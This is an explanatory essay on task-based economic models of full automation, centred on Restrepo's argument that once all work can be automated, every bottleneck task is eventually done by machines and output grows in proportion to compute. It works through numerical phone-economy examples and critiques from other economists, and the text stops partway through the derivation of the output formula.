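# Growth when every task is a bottleneck: how output depends on compute once all work can be automated

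## The parts of the model: tasks, people and compute

Economists who study automation often model production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. A group of recent models assumes that machines can do every task if the economy has enough computing power. The central one is in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI. It describes the long run, after artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived and computing power has become plentiful. Restrepo finds that output then grows at the same rate as compute, meaning the number of computations the economy can perform per unit of time. In the special case where growth needs every kind of work, output is proportional to compute plus human labour, with each worker counted as a certain amount of compute.

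### Production functions

A production function gives the output for every combination of inputs. Suppose a phone maker needs only two tasks, design and assembly, and its hourly output is the square root of units of design times units of assembly. Four units of design and nine of assembly then produce √36 = 6 phones an hour.

This function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the quantity of every task doubles output. Eight units of design and eighteen of assembly therefore yield twelve phones. If the firm doubles design alone, output rises only to about 8.5 phones.

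The marginal product of a task is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. With four units of design and nine of assembly, a fifth unit of design adds 0.71 phones and a sixth adds 0.64. The gains shrink because each new unit of design has less assembly to go with it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists infer it from how firms respond to price changes. If assembly doubles in price relative to design, a firm with σ = 2 cuts its ratio of assembly to design to a quarter of its previous level. The phone maker above has σ = 1 and cuts the ratio to a half. A firm with σ = ½ cuts it only to 71 percent, so it spends more on assembly relative to design than before. Tasks are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

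### Where task models come from

Making a real phone takes many more than two tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) lists designing the phone, making its chips, batteries, cameras and sensors, assembling it, doing back-office work and quality control, and marketing it and transporting it to buyers. A firm can give assembly to craft workers, to low-skill workers, to people using computerised equipment or to robots. New technology changes which of these options exist and which is cheapest. Earlier models of wages could not represent this, because in them technology only made workers or machines more productive at what they already did.

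*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the first task model to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) turned the idea into a theory of growth in which inventions save labour but require capital, so only countries with high productivity adopt them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a simplified version of Zeira's model. One unit of labour does one unit of a task; after automation, one unit of capital does it instead. The tasks combine with σ = 1. Capital's share of income then equals the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. Long-run growth in output per person is g/(1 − that share), where g is the growth rate of general productivity. If g is 1 percent a year, raising the automated share from one third to one half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent.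 The model fits the twentieth century badly, because automation continued throughout while growth rates and capital's share stayed fairly stable.

Economists have proposed two main fixes. Acemoglu and Restrepo added the invention of new tasks for people, which can keep the automated share constant if it happens as fast as automation. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ below 1, so that the tasks people still do act as "weak links" that limit total output. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so some tasks are always left for people. Capital's share of income levels off at about one third, because the shrinking set of human tasks becomes more and more expensive relative to the rest.

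All work can be automated in Restrepo's economy. It can also be automated in the closest companion model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), if there is an upper limit to how much compute human tasks require. That model ranks tasks by the compute a machine needs for them, and machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time. With an upper limit, the threshold passes the last task in finite time. Korinek and Suh work mostly with σ below 1, one kind of labour, and capital in general as the machine input. Restrepo leaves σ open, allows many kinds of skill and makes compute the machine input.

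### Restrepo's economy

The economy has a finite list of tasks, which Restrepo calls types of "work". Each task is labelled ω, and the full list, Ω, covers all valuable work. New tasks, which sustained demand for labour in Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier model, therefore have no separate role. This assumption is more plausible if tasks are very small. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations mostly recombine old mental operations. A prompt engineer, for example, defines a desired output, writes a request, reads the answer and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before language models existed.

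The quantity of each task comes from people and machines together:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

Here L(ω) is the labour used on the task and Q(ω) is the compute used on it. Restrepo chooses units so that one person does one unit of a task per unit of time. The task's compute requirement, α(ω), is the compute needed to do what one person does, and better algorithms lower it. If the requirement is 2, five people and six units of compute produce 5 + 6/2 = 8 units of the task. If it is infinite, machines cannot do the task, and the second term is zero however much compute the economy has.

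The plus sign is a strong assumption, because it means that a machine's unit of work counts for exactly as much as a person's and that the machine needs no human guidance to produce it. *Automation*, a survey by Restrepo (2023), defends this assumption for narrow tasks. It gives the examples of a welding robot, which completely replaces a welder at welding car parts, and order-handling software, which replaces the clerk who used to take and dispatch orders. The survey also notes that some machines need other workers beside them, as the early spinning machines did, and that some customers prefer to deal with a person. Perfect substitution within a task does not make people and machines perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that each specialises in the tasks where it has the comparative advantage, and the two then depend on each other.

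People are grouped by skill, with H(s) people in the group with skill s. Each skill covers its own set of tasks, with no overlap between skills, so the total labour used on the tasks in that set cannot exceed H(s). The model allows anything from one task per skill to a single skill that covers every task. Compute can be divided among all tasks in any way, as long as the total used does not exceed Q, the amount of compute in the economy.

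Finally, a production function F turns the quantities of all tasks into output, Y. Restrepo gives no formula for F but assumes that it has constant returns to scale and that more of any task raises output. F must also be smooth and concave, so a task's marginal product cannot rise as that task alone expands. In the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo describes Y as "output or utility". Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, object to this double meaning, pointing out that F first turns tasks into goods and then turns goods into consumers' welfare. Constant returns may be reasonable for the first step but wrong for the second. Constant returns in the second step imply that, at given prices, a society twice as rich buys twice as much of everything, whereas people who grow richer shift their spending towards things like healthcare, entertainment and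 education. I think this objection matters because Restrepo's proof that output becomes proportional to compute uses constant returns directly.

Restrepo assumes that markets are competitive, meaning that labour and compute go where they raise total output the most and each earns its marginal product. Suppose the phone maker is a whole economy of ten people, each able to do either task. Without machines, five people design and five assemble, making √25 = 5 phones an hour. Now suppose machines can do design, with a compute requirement of 2, but not assembly, and the economy has 20 units of compute. The compute supplies ten units of design, all ten people move to assembly, and output doubles to √100 = 10 phones an hour. One more unit of either task would add half a phone an hour, so each worker earns half a phone an hour. A unit of compute does half a unit of design, so it earns a quarter of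 a phone an hour. Wages and compute income each come to five phones an hour, which add up to total output, as they must under constant returns.

### The two premises

Restrepo's first premise is that the economy develops AGI, by which he means that every task's compute requirement becomes finite by some date and then settles at a positive terminal value, α(ω). AGI is thus a state of knowledge. Restrepo compares it to a recipe, with compute as the ingredient, so a society could have the full recipe but very little compute. Because the terminal values are positive, machine work always uses compute that could have gone elsewhere.

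Most other definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do. Korinek and Suh define it as the ability of AI systems to perform every task humans can, and Thompson and colleagues note that technical definitions concern cognitive capabilities rather than economic performance. Restrepo's definition also includes the compute each task requires. Thompson and colleagues propose a weaker version of Restrepo's definition, in which AGI exists once machines can do, with finite compute, a set of tasks whose expansion is enough by itself to make output grow without limit. Under that definition, a few tasks could be left to people forever without affecting long-run growth.

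The second premise is that compute is finite at every moment but grows without bound. The main results don't require exponential growth, only that Q eventually becomes large. Restrepo takes the path of Q as given, so nobody in the basic model decides how many data centres to build. As support for the premise, he cites the rise in world computing capacity from about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, and he puts the present peak at 10²¹, based on an estimate for early 2023. Estimates for a single human brain run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Taken at face value, these figures make the machines of 2023 equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, so the abundance the premise describes was still far off. Restrepo also cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the very long run. Strictly speaking, that is a ceiling on growth, but it is remote, and nearer limits may matter more.

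Neither premise implies that machines take over a task as soon as they can do it. Suppose that, in the phone economy with its 20 units of compute, assembly can be automated at a compute requirement of 8. Assembling one unit by machine would take eight units of compute away from design, where each adds a quarter of a phone. The economy would lose about two phones and gain half of one, so people keep doing the assembly. If compute rises to 80 units, design rises to 40 and output to 20. Compute is now less scarce, so each unit adds only an eighth of a phone, while an extra unit of assembly adds a whole one. Moving eight units of compute from design to assembly would now lose one phone and gain one. If compute rises any further, machines start to assemble phones alongside the ten workers.

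Machines may be able to do many tasks that are not yet profitable to automate. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that employers would still find people cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The length of that delay depends heavily on how fast costs are assumed to fall.

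### Physical work and the human touch

A definition of AGI that covers all valuable work has to include physical work such as bricklaying and nursing. For this work, Restrepo assumes that computer systems can control whatever machinery a task needs, and he reinterprets Q as a bundle of energy and computing power. The slides add actuators, the parts that let a machine move things, to the bundle. Physical tasks can take a great deal of computing. Korinek and Suh observe that this is true of walking on two legs over uneven ground, which feels effortless to a person. The bundle leaves out materials and space, however. Thompson and colleagues note that the results also require AI to replace the use of these, and rare minerals are an obvious difficulty.

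Restrepo treats work that people value for its human touch differently, giving it a high but finite compute requirement, α. He claims that enough compute can outweigh whatever a machine lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human instead. He doubts even more that parents would keep a sick child from a far better diagnostician because it was a machine. Such systems might cost too much to be worth running, but a high α allows for that.

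The argument is persuasive for tasks where people want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but much weaker where they want a person to do the task. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which appeals to people because of human struggle and achievement. No amount of compute can make a machine a human runner. Korinek and Suh add that a society may decide to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even when it could automate their work. For tasks like these, it seems more accurate to set α to infinity, in which case the first premise fails.

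In the slides, Restrepo accepts that all the value in arts and sports may come from watching humans perform. But he argues that human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that it is hard to see anything people value for cultural reasons as a bottleneck, meaning a task that must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. This reply no longer relies on a finite compute requirement.

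## What makes a task a bottleneck

Restrepo sorts tasks by what happens to them as output grows without limit. A task is a bottleneck if, on every path along which output grows without limit, its quantity or its marginal product does too. Every other task is supplementary, meaning that on at least one such path its quantity and marginal product both stay below some ceiling.

Growing without limit is a stronger condition than growing, because a marginal product that rises from 1 to 1.9 to 1.99 but never reaches 2 is still growing. In a competitive market, a task's marginal product equals its price, measured in units of output. So if a bottleneck task stops expanding while output keeps growing, its price rises without limit. The price of a supplementary task can stay below a ceiling under the same conditions.

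The definition depends only on the production function, F, not on whether people or machines do the task or how much compute it requires. Most people use the word "bottleneck" differently. Fradkin reports in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast with his fellow economist Benzell, that one of the main comments at the conference where Restrepo presented the chapter was that he should rename the term. The audience was thinking of small steps in today's production that AI still needs a person for, such as supplying a bank account number. Restrepo means work that an economy keeps needing, or values more and more, however large it grows.

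### Testing the definition with σ

Many models give every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, σ. With two tasks, the production function is then:

Y = (X₁^r + X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

To find the marginal product of task 2, first raise both sides to the power r, which gives Y^r = X₁^r + X₂^r. A small increase in X₂ raises or lowers the right side by r·X₂^(r−1) per unit. The left side changes by r·Y^(r−1) for each unit of extra output. Since the two changes must be equal, the extra output per unit of X₂ is X₂^(r−1) / Y^(r−1). Because 1 − r = 1/σ, this simplifies to:

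marginal product of task 2 = (Y/X₂)^(1/σ)

The formula for Y is undefined at σ = 1, where r is zero. The function then becomes a product, such as the phone maker's √(X₁·X₂), and the marginal product of task 2 is half of Y/X₂.

Now hold task 2 at one unit and let task 1 expand:

| Units of task 1 | Output, σ = ½ | Marginal product of task 2, σ = ½ | Output, σ = 1 | Marginal product of task 2, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 | Marginal product of task 2, σ = 2 |
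|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 10 | 5 | 121 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 100 | 50 | 10,201 | 101 |

With σ = ½, output approaches 1 but never reaches it. The same happens whenever σ is below 1, because the power r is then negative. As task 1 expands, X₁^r shrinks towards zero and output approaches X₂. Output can grow without limit only if task 2 does too, which makes task 2 a bottleneck.

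When σ = 1, output grows without limit even if task 2 stays fixed, but task 2 is again a bottleneck because its marginal product grows in proportion to output.

Task 2 is a bottleneck when σ = 2, even though the economy could abandon it and still grow forever, with output equal to X₁. If task 2 is fixed at one unit, its marginal product is the square root of output, which rises without limit as output grows. More generally, the marginal product of task 2 is (Y/X₂)^(1/σ), which grows without limit at any finite σ if X₂ stays fixed and Y grows without limit. Every task in this production function is therefore a bottleneck unless σ is infinite. In that case output is X₁ + X₂, so an extra unit of either task always adds one unit of output, and both tasks are supplementary.

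However, this value can grow extremely slowly when σ is high. Output must reach a million for the marginal product of task 2 to reach 1,000 if σ = 2, and 10³⁰ if σ = 10. So a task can be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition and still not become very valuable in any economy that is likely to exist.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

Economists also use the stricter idea of a weak link, a task that caps total output if it stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of automation around weak links and therefore set σ below 1. In the simplest version of their production function, if every task but one is infinite, output equals the quantity of the remaining task. If the other tasks are finite, output is lower. Every weak link is a bottleneck, but the table shows that some bottlenecks are not weak links. When σ is 1 or 2, task 2 is a bottleneck, yet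 output grows without limit while task 2 stays at one unit.

By Restrepo's definition, tasks in this production function are still bottlenecks when σ is above 1 but finite, because the marginal product of a fixed task still grows without limit. In the podcast, Benzell instead suggests that they are bottlenecks when σ is 1 or less and supplementary when σ is above 1, which would also be a reasonable way to classify tasks.

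A July 2025 draft of Restrepo's chapter may have added to the confusion by describing a bottleneck that fails to expand as "capturing an expanding share of output". The October version leaves the phrase out. A task's share of output is its marginal product times its quantity, divided by Y. In the last row of the table, the share of task 2 is 99.99 percent with σ = ½, 50 percent with σ = 1 and about 1 percent with σ = 2. So the share of a fixed task expands only if σ is below 1. With σ above 1, its price rises forever while its share shrinks towards zero.

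There is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1 in today's economy. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds on σ between tasks, because a firm facing higher wages can also automate some tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. They also point to computers, because an input that expands much faster than everything else should lose income share if σ is below 1. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US private business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The share rose in the late 1990s, so the fit isn't perfect.

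All of this evidence comes from economies near their present size and mix of tasks. But Restrepo's definition is about an economy that grows without limit, and σ may change as it grows.

### Functions with supplementary tasks

Suppose that task 1 is making phones and task 2 is decorating them, and that output is:

Y = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂)

This function has constant returns to scale. Plain phones contribute the first term, and decoration contributes the second. The marginal product of decoration is (X₁/(X₁ + X₂))², which never exceeds 1. With one unit of decoration and 10,000 units of phone-making, output is almost 10,001 and the marginal product of decoration is about 0.9998. Decoration is therefore supplementary. Phone-making is a bottleneck and also a weak link, since the second term never exceeds X₁, so output can't exceed twice X₁.

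The second term is the same function as the σ = ½ case in the table, and on its own it would make decoration a weak link. Decoration is supplementary only because phones also have value without it.

This example also shows that an estimate of σ establishes little about the long run, because σ can change with the mix of tasks. Between phone-making and decoration, σ is 0.83 when the economy has equal amounts of the two, but about 50 when it has 100 times as much phone-making as decoration. An economist who measured σ at equal amounts and assumed it was constant would wrongly conclude that decoration was a weak link.

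Thompson and colleagues give an example in which no task is a bottleneck. They use a Kimball aggregator, a production function that defines output indirectly. Output is whatever value of Y makes the following equation true:

K(X₁/Y) + K(X₂/Y) + … = 1

Here K is an increasing, concave function with K(0) = 0 and K(1) = 1. The production function with a constant σ above 1 is the special case K(x) = x^r. This function is infinitely steep at zero, whereas Thompson and colleagues give K a finite slope there. As output grows and a task stays fixed, X/Y falls towards zero, so the task's marginal product comes to depend on K's slope at zero and is bounded above if that slope is finite.

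To see this with numbers, take two tasks and let K(x) = 2x/(1 + x), which has a slope of 2 at zero. Solving the equation for output gives:

Y = ½·(X₁ + X₂ + √((X₁ + X₂)² + 12·X₁·X₂))

With task 2 again held at one unit, output rises from 3 to 103.9 to about 10,004 as task 1 expands from 1 to 100 to 10,000 units. The marginal product of task 2 rises from 1.5 to 3.8 to just under 4, and never exceeds 4. The two tasks enter the function in the same way, so the same holds for task 1 if task 2 expands instead. The economy can grow without limit by expanding either task alone, but it can't grow if both stay fixed. This reasoning underlies the weaker definition of AGI that Thompson and colleagues propose, in which machines need only be able to do enough tasks to keep output growing.

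Whether a task is a bottleneck in functions like these depends on whether there is a limit to the price people would pay for a little more of it, however rich they became. The usual production function with a constant, finite σ rules out such a limit by assumption. Data from today's economy can't settle the question, because no economy has grown a millionfold while the amount of one task stayed fixed.

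### Restrepo's examples

Restrepo's possible bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions, delivering goods, and providing policing and national defence. His possible supplementary tasks include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. The July draft adds fine dining, religious and civic organisations, and nature preservation. Restrepo says the examples are only illustrative, since the boundary between the two groups will depend on what people want in the future, how the economy produces it, what alternatives exist and which dangers people face.

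Restrepo explains the supplementary examples by saying that people would value this work but would not regard a reduction in its supply as a crisis. This test is looser than his definition. In the σ = 2 economy, losing task 2 would never stop growth, but task 2 is a bottleneck. Conversely, a collapse in the food supply would be a catastrophe, but feeding people could be supplementary under the definition. If the population is constant and everyone has plenty to eat, an extra meal may never become very valuable, however much the rest of the economy grows. Fradkin makes a similar point about live music, arguing that the world needs only so many performances.

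Restrepo also raises the possibility that much of today's work is supplementary and that machines will never take it over, because compute will go to problems such as fusion energy and defence against asteroids. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026) presents this as the chapter's main conclusion. That goes too far, because the model contains no estimate of how much work is supplementary, and machines may end up doing supplementary tasks too.

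### When richer people want different things

The food example conflicts with the assumption of constant returns to scale. Under constant returns, a task's marginal product depends only on the proportions between tasks, not on the size of the economy. Extra food therefore has the same marginal product in an economy with one unit of food and 1,000 units of everything else as in an economy with a thousandth of a unit of food and one unit of everything else. But if one unit of food is enough for everyone, people in the first economy eat well, while people in the second may starve.

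Strong evidence supports Thompson and colleagues' objection that demand shifts as people grow richer. They cite *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which studies household spending in the United States and India and the movement of workers between sectors in 39 countries since the Second World War. As income rises, spending shifts from agriculture towards manufacturing and, even more strongly, towards services. The shift does not weaken as countries become rich. In the paper's estimated model, rising income accounts for more than 73 percent of the movement of employment between sectors within countries, and changes in relative prices account for the rest.

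Their model shows what happens to bottlenecks when demand shifts in this way. With σ = ½, two goods and equal weights, it becomes:

C^ε₁/X₁ + C^ε₂/X₂ = 1

C is an index of real consumption, and the two ε's determine how fast the need for each good grows with income. If both equal 1, this is the σ = ½ function in the table, with constant returns. Suppose instead that good 1 is food, with an ε of ½, and good 2 is healthcare, with an ε of 1. Neither term can exceed 1, so the square root of C can't exceed the quantity of food. Food is still a weak link, but a hundredfold rise in C raises the minimum quantity of food only tenfold.

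Shifting demand therefore doesn't necessarily turn bottlenecks into supplementary tasks, but different bottlenecks can grow at different rates. The relative value of food and healthcare also changes even if the economy doubles both, which can't happen under constant returns.

The shift could also turn some of Restrepo's supplementary tasks into bottlenecks. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that richer people increasingly want services they value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, care and hospitality. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much higher for in-person dining, entertainment and education. If this pattern continued without limit, hospitality would become ever more valuable as output grew.

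In a reply to the essay, the economist Philip Trammell points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to inventors, who keep creating new things to buy that don't depend on a human provider. The low share is good evidence that human performance is not a weak link, but weaker evidence that it is supplementary, because with σ above 1 a task's share of spending can fall towards zero while its price rises without limit.

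### Could every task be a bottleneck?

Restrepo treats an economy in which every task is a bottleneck as a special case. He uses it to explain his main result and, for clarity, assumes it when he analyses the transition to AGI and the automation of research. The usual production function also makes every task a bottleneck at any finite σ, but this follows from the choice of formula. Thompson and colleagues' example shows that a similar formula can lead to the opposite conclusion.

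It is also less plausible that every task is a bottleneck if tasks are very small, as Restrepo's complete list of all valuable work seems to require. Producing energy may well be a bottleneck, but if solar and wind power are perfect substitutes, building solar panels is supplementary, because the economy can build more wind turbines without adding panels. A long enough list of tasks would probably contain many pairs like this. It is therefore unlikely that literally every task is a bottleneck, though this may be a reasonable approximation if the tasks are broad ones such as energy, transport and science.

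Fradkin doubts the pure case for another reason. He asks what a person would do in a fully automated chip factory, and suspects that people there would cost more to feed than they contributed. His doubt is about whether people could still add anything to bottleneck work alongside machines, not about whether the work is a bottleneck.

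## Why every bottleneck task is automated in the end

Restrepo first shows (Proposition 1) that machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, while some supplementary tasks may be left to people alone. If every task is a bottleneck, machines eventually work on all of them.

A task counts as automated here once some compute goes into it, even if people still do it too. Restrepo notes that people and AI systems may do bottleneck work jointly, with the human part adding to the total. So the proposition rules out only bottleneck tasks that people do alone forever.

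### The proof

Suppose that only people ever do some bottleneck task. Restrepo shows that the economy could eventually produce more by moving compute into that task. In a competitive market some firm would do this, so people can't remain the only ones doing the task.

The argument starts with a floor under output. An economy with N tasks could always split its compute evenly, giving Q/N to each. A task with compute requirement α(ω) would then get Q/(N·α(ω)) units of machine work, plus whatever people added. Each of these machine quantities is proportional to Q, so under constant returns to scale the output from them is too:

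Y ≥ F({1/(N·α(ω))})·Q

The term in front of Q is what the economy would produce with one unit of compute and no people. It is a fixed positive number because there are finitely many tasks and each requires a finite amount of compute. Output therefore grows without limit as compute does. In the phone economy, where a unit of design requires two units of compute and a unit of assembly requires eight, splitting compute evenly yields Q/4 units of design and Q/16 of assembly, enough for √(Q/4 × Q/16) = Q/8 phones an hour. Output is at least this high, because the economy would choose a different split only if it produced at least as much.

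Restrepo's printed proof contains a small error here. It uses the final compute requirements even while the actual ones are still falling. Machines need more compute during that period, so the true floor is lower. Using the requirements at some earlier date when all of them are already finite fixes this. If assembly still takes 32 units of compute at that date, the floor is Q/16 instead of Q/8, and it remains valid as the requirement falls.

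If only people do a bottleneck task, a fixed workforce puts a ceiling on its quantity. Because the task is a bottleneck, its marginal product must then grow without limit as output does. The same argument applies to a growing population if compute per person grows without limit, because under constant returns marginal products depend only on the proportions between tasks.

A machine needs α units of compute to add one unit of the human task. Taking that compute from other uses lowers output there by about A·α, where A is the marginal product of compute. Once the compute requirements have settled, A can't rise as compute grows. Restrepo proves this by averaging two plans. The phone economy makes 10 phones an hour with 20 units of compute and 20 with 80 units. With 50 units, it could follow a plan halfway between those two, which would make at least 15 phones an hour because F is concave. It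 actually makes 15.8. The graph of output against compute therefore never gets steeper, and its slope is A.

A can jump before the requirements settle. If a better algorithm halved the requirement for design, A would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 phones in the economy with 20 units. Restrepo's premise also allows requirements to approach their terminal values forever without reaching them. Even then, A has an upper limit, because income from compute can't exceed total output, and output per unit of compute is bounded.

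So the marginal product of the human task eventually exceeds any fixed level, while the cost of automating it stays bounded. At some date the gain from automation exceeds the cost, and the task is automated. Nor can the task keep returning to people alone. If it did, the same argument would apply to the dates when only people did it, and at some of those dates the gain from automating it would exceed the cost.

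### A growing imbalance

Restrepo also explains the result as a problem of balance. If machines do some tasks and people do the rest, output from the machine tasks grows with compute while output from the human tasks stays the same. The table shows what happens in the phone economy when machines do all the design and ten people do all the assembly.

| Compute | Units of design | Phones an hour | Value of one more unit of assembly, in phones | Value of the compute a machine needs for it, in phones |
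|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 320 | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.1 |

Beyond 80 units, this division of work wastes compute. With 8,000 units, the economy has 4,000 units of design and only ten of assembly, and it makes 200 phones. If it moved 3,960 units of compute into assembly, machines would add 495 units of assembly to the ten that people still do, and the economy would make 1,010 phones.

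In this example, automation becomes attractive because assembly becomes more valuable while compute becomes less valuable. For weak links, the fall in compute's value is the main reason. In the two-task economy with σ = ½, the marginal product of the fixed human task never exceeds 1, but once there are 100 units of the machine task, one more unit of it adds only about 0.0001 to output. If only people performed the weak-link task, output would level off, which contradicts the floor under output. In his slides, Restrepo treats this case separately from the one in which the value of the human task grows without limit.

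Benzell and Fradkin give the intuition in their podcast: if anything is holding the machines back, they will do more of it.

### The objection from comparative advantage

The result seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo. Under this principle, two trading partners can both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. Some people conclude from this that humans will always have work, however advanced AI becomes. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay rebutting the economics writer Noah Smith, describes this as a common claim in discussions of AI.

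Restrepo raises the objection himself. He compares the economy to one that trades with "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the slides, Restrepo asks why that country shouldn't make all the bread while the human country makes all the wine.

In the phone economy, people have the comparative advantage in assembly, because a person who assembles one unit gives up one unit of design, while a machine that does so uses compute that could have done four. This does not by itself mean that machines should only design and people should only assemble.

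Restrepo replies that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, the theory predicts only that at least one country will specialise. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007) describes the two possible outcomes. If each country can meet enough of the world's demand for the good in which it has a comparative advantage, both specialise, and the relative price settles between the two countries' relative costs. If one country is too small to do this, it still specialises, but the larger country makes both goods and its costs set the price.

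The phone economy passes from one outcome to the other as compute grows. From 20 to 80 units of compute, machines only design and people only assemble, while the price of assembly rises from one unit of design to four. At that price, it becomes worthwhile to use machines for assembly too. The price then stays at four, however much compute the economy adds. People still specialise in assembly, where they have a comparative advantage.

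The human country must eventually become the smaller one, because its workforce is fixed while compute grows without limit. Deardorff points out that the larger country then gains nothing from trade, since it faces the same prices it would face without trade. In the phone economy, each unit of compute eventually earns an eighth of a phone an hour, which is what it would earn if there were no people.

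Comparative advantage can also fail to determine who does a task when tasks are linked. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) studies jobs made up of a sequence of steps. The cheapest arrangement can give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply in isolation, because the costs of the neighbouring steps matter too. Restrepo's model leaves out these links, and adding them could mean that some tasks are automated sooner.

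### Where the proof can fail

If a task has an infinite compute requirement, the final comparison fails, because no amount of compute can produce any of it. Output may still grow. If machines could never assemble phones, ten assemblers and Q units of compute would make √(5Q) phones an hour, and the price of assembly would rise forever without leading to automation. With σ = ½, the lower bound on output would also fail, because the ten assemblers would cap production.

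Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check what AI systems do will limit growth. Compute keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but human time limits the checking. They warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. This would contradict Proposition 1 only if reliable checking were a bottleneck with an infinite compute requirement. Current systems' shared blind spots are weak evidence for that, since better methods might remove them. If the requirement is finite, however large, machines eventually do the checking too.

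If compute stops growing, the value of the human task can level off before automation becomes worthwhile. Suppose the phone economy never gets beyond 60 units of compute. One more unit of assembly is then worth 0.87 phones, but the compute needed to automate it is worth 1.15 phones, so people keep doing all the assembly even though machines could do it. Thompson and colleagues take this possibility seriously, because if the cost of automating tasks falls slowly, investment in compute may not be profitable, and the economy could settle at a point where compute remains bounded. Compute doesn't have to grow forever for assembly to be automated, though. In this example, it only has to exceed 80 units.

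The value of human work on a supplementary task may never rise enough to justify automating it. In the economy where decoration adds value to phones, a unit of decoration is never worth more than one unit of output. Suppose making a phone takes one unit of compute, so each unit of compute used to make phones always adds at least one unit of output. If a machine needs three units of compute to produce one unit of decoration, automating that unit gives up at least three units of output and gains at most one, so people keep doing the decoration however large the economy becomes. If a machine needs only half a unit of compute, machines start doing decoration once the economy makes enough phones.

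Buyers value decoration equally in both versions of this example, and its compute requirement determines whether machines do it. Fortune (2026) leaves out this requirement when it says that human jobs survive in Restrepo's model because most work isn't important enough to replace.

### How long it could take

Proposition 1 shows that automating each task becomes worthwhile once there is enough compute, but it doesn't give a date, and the amount needed can be extremely large. If design and assembly are combined with equal weights and a constant σ, machines begin to assemble when compute reaches 20 × 4^σ units. That is 40 units with σ = ½, 80 with σ = 1, 320 with σ = 2 and about 21 million with σ = 10. Assembly is a bottleneck in all four cases. If compute started at 20 units and doubled every year, machines would begin to assemble after one, two, four and twenty years respectively.

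The 4 in that formula is the compute requirement of assembly divided by that of design. If assembly required a million times more compute, the σ = 1 economy would need about four million times its initial compute before machines began to assemble. The σ = 10 economy would need about 10⁶⁶ times its initial compute. Restrepo's figures for present computing capacity and the very long run differ by a factor of only 10³³. So a task can satisfy every condition of the proposition and still never be worth automating with the compute that is physically possible. The evidence that σ is below 1 today favours the shorter waits, at least for broad tasks, but it doesn't establish how large the compute requirements are.

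Fradkin doubts that a result about the limit reveals much about the next hundred years. Benzell imagines machines doing 90 percent of jobs, then 95, then 97, and thinks the last few jobs could still be essential enough a century after AGI to give people a large share of income.

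## Why output becomes proportional to compute

Once machines work on every task, a simple formula gives total output. For an economy in which every task is a bottleneck, Restrepo's Proposition 2 states that output converges to:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is all human labour measured in units of compute, and A is the constant output per unit of compute. Since H stays fixed while Q grows without limit, output becomes almost exactly proportional to compute.

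### Pooling people and compute

The derivation starts from the quantity of a single task, X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω). Multiplying both sides by the compute requirement gives:

α(ω)·X(ω) = α(ω)·L(ω) + Q(ω)

The left side is the compute that machines would need to do the whole task alone. On the right side, each worker counts as the α(ω) units of compute that they save. In the phone economy, a machine needs eight units of compute to match one assembler, so ten assemblers count as 80 units.

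Adding up this equation over all tasks shows that the economy divides a single pool, made up of Q and the compute that all the workers save. No task can get less than its own workers supply, because the 80 units that the assemblers represent can't run design software. This restriction no longer affects the result once machines work on every task, because the economy can then adjust every task up or down by moving compute alone.

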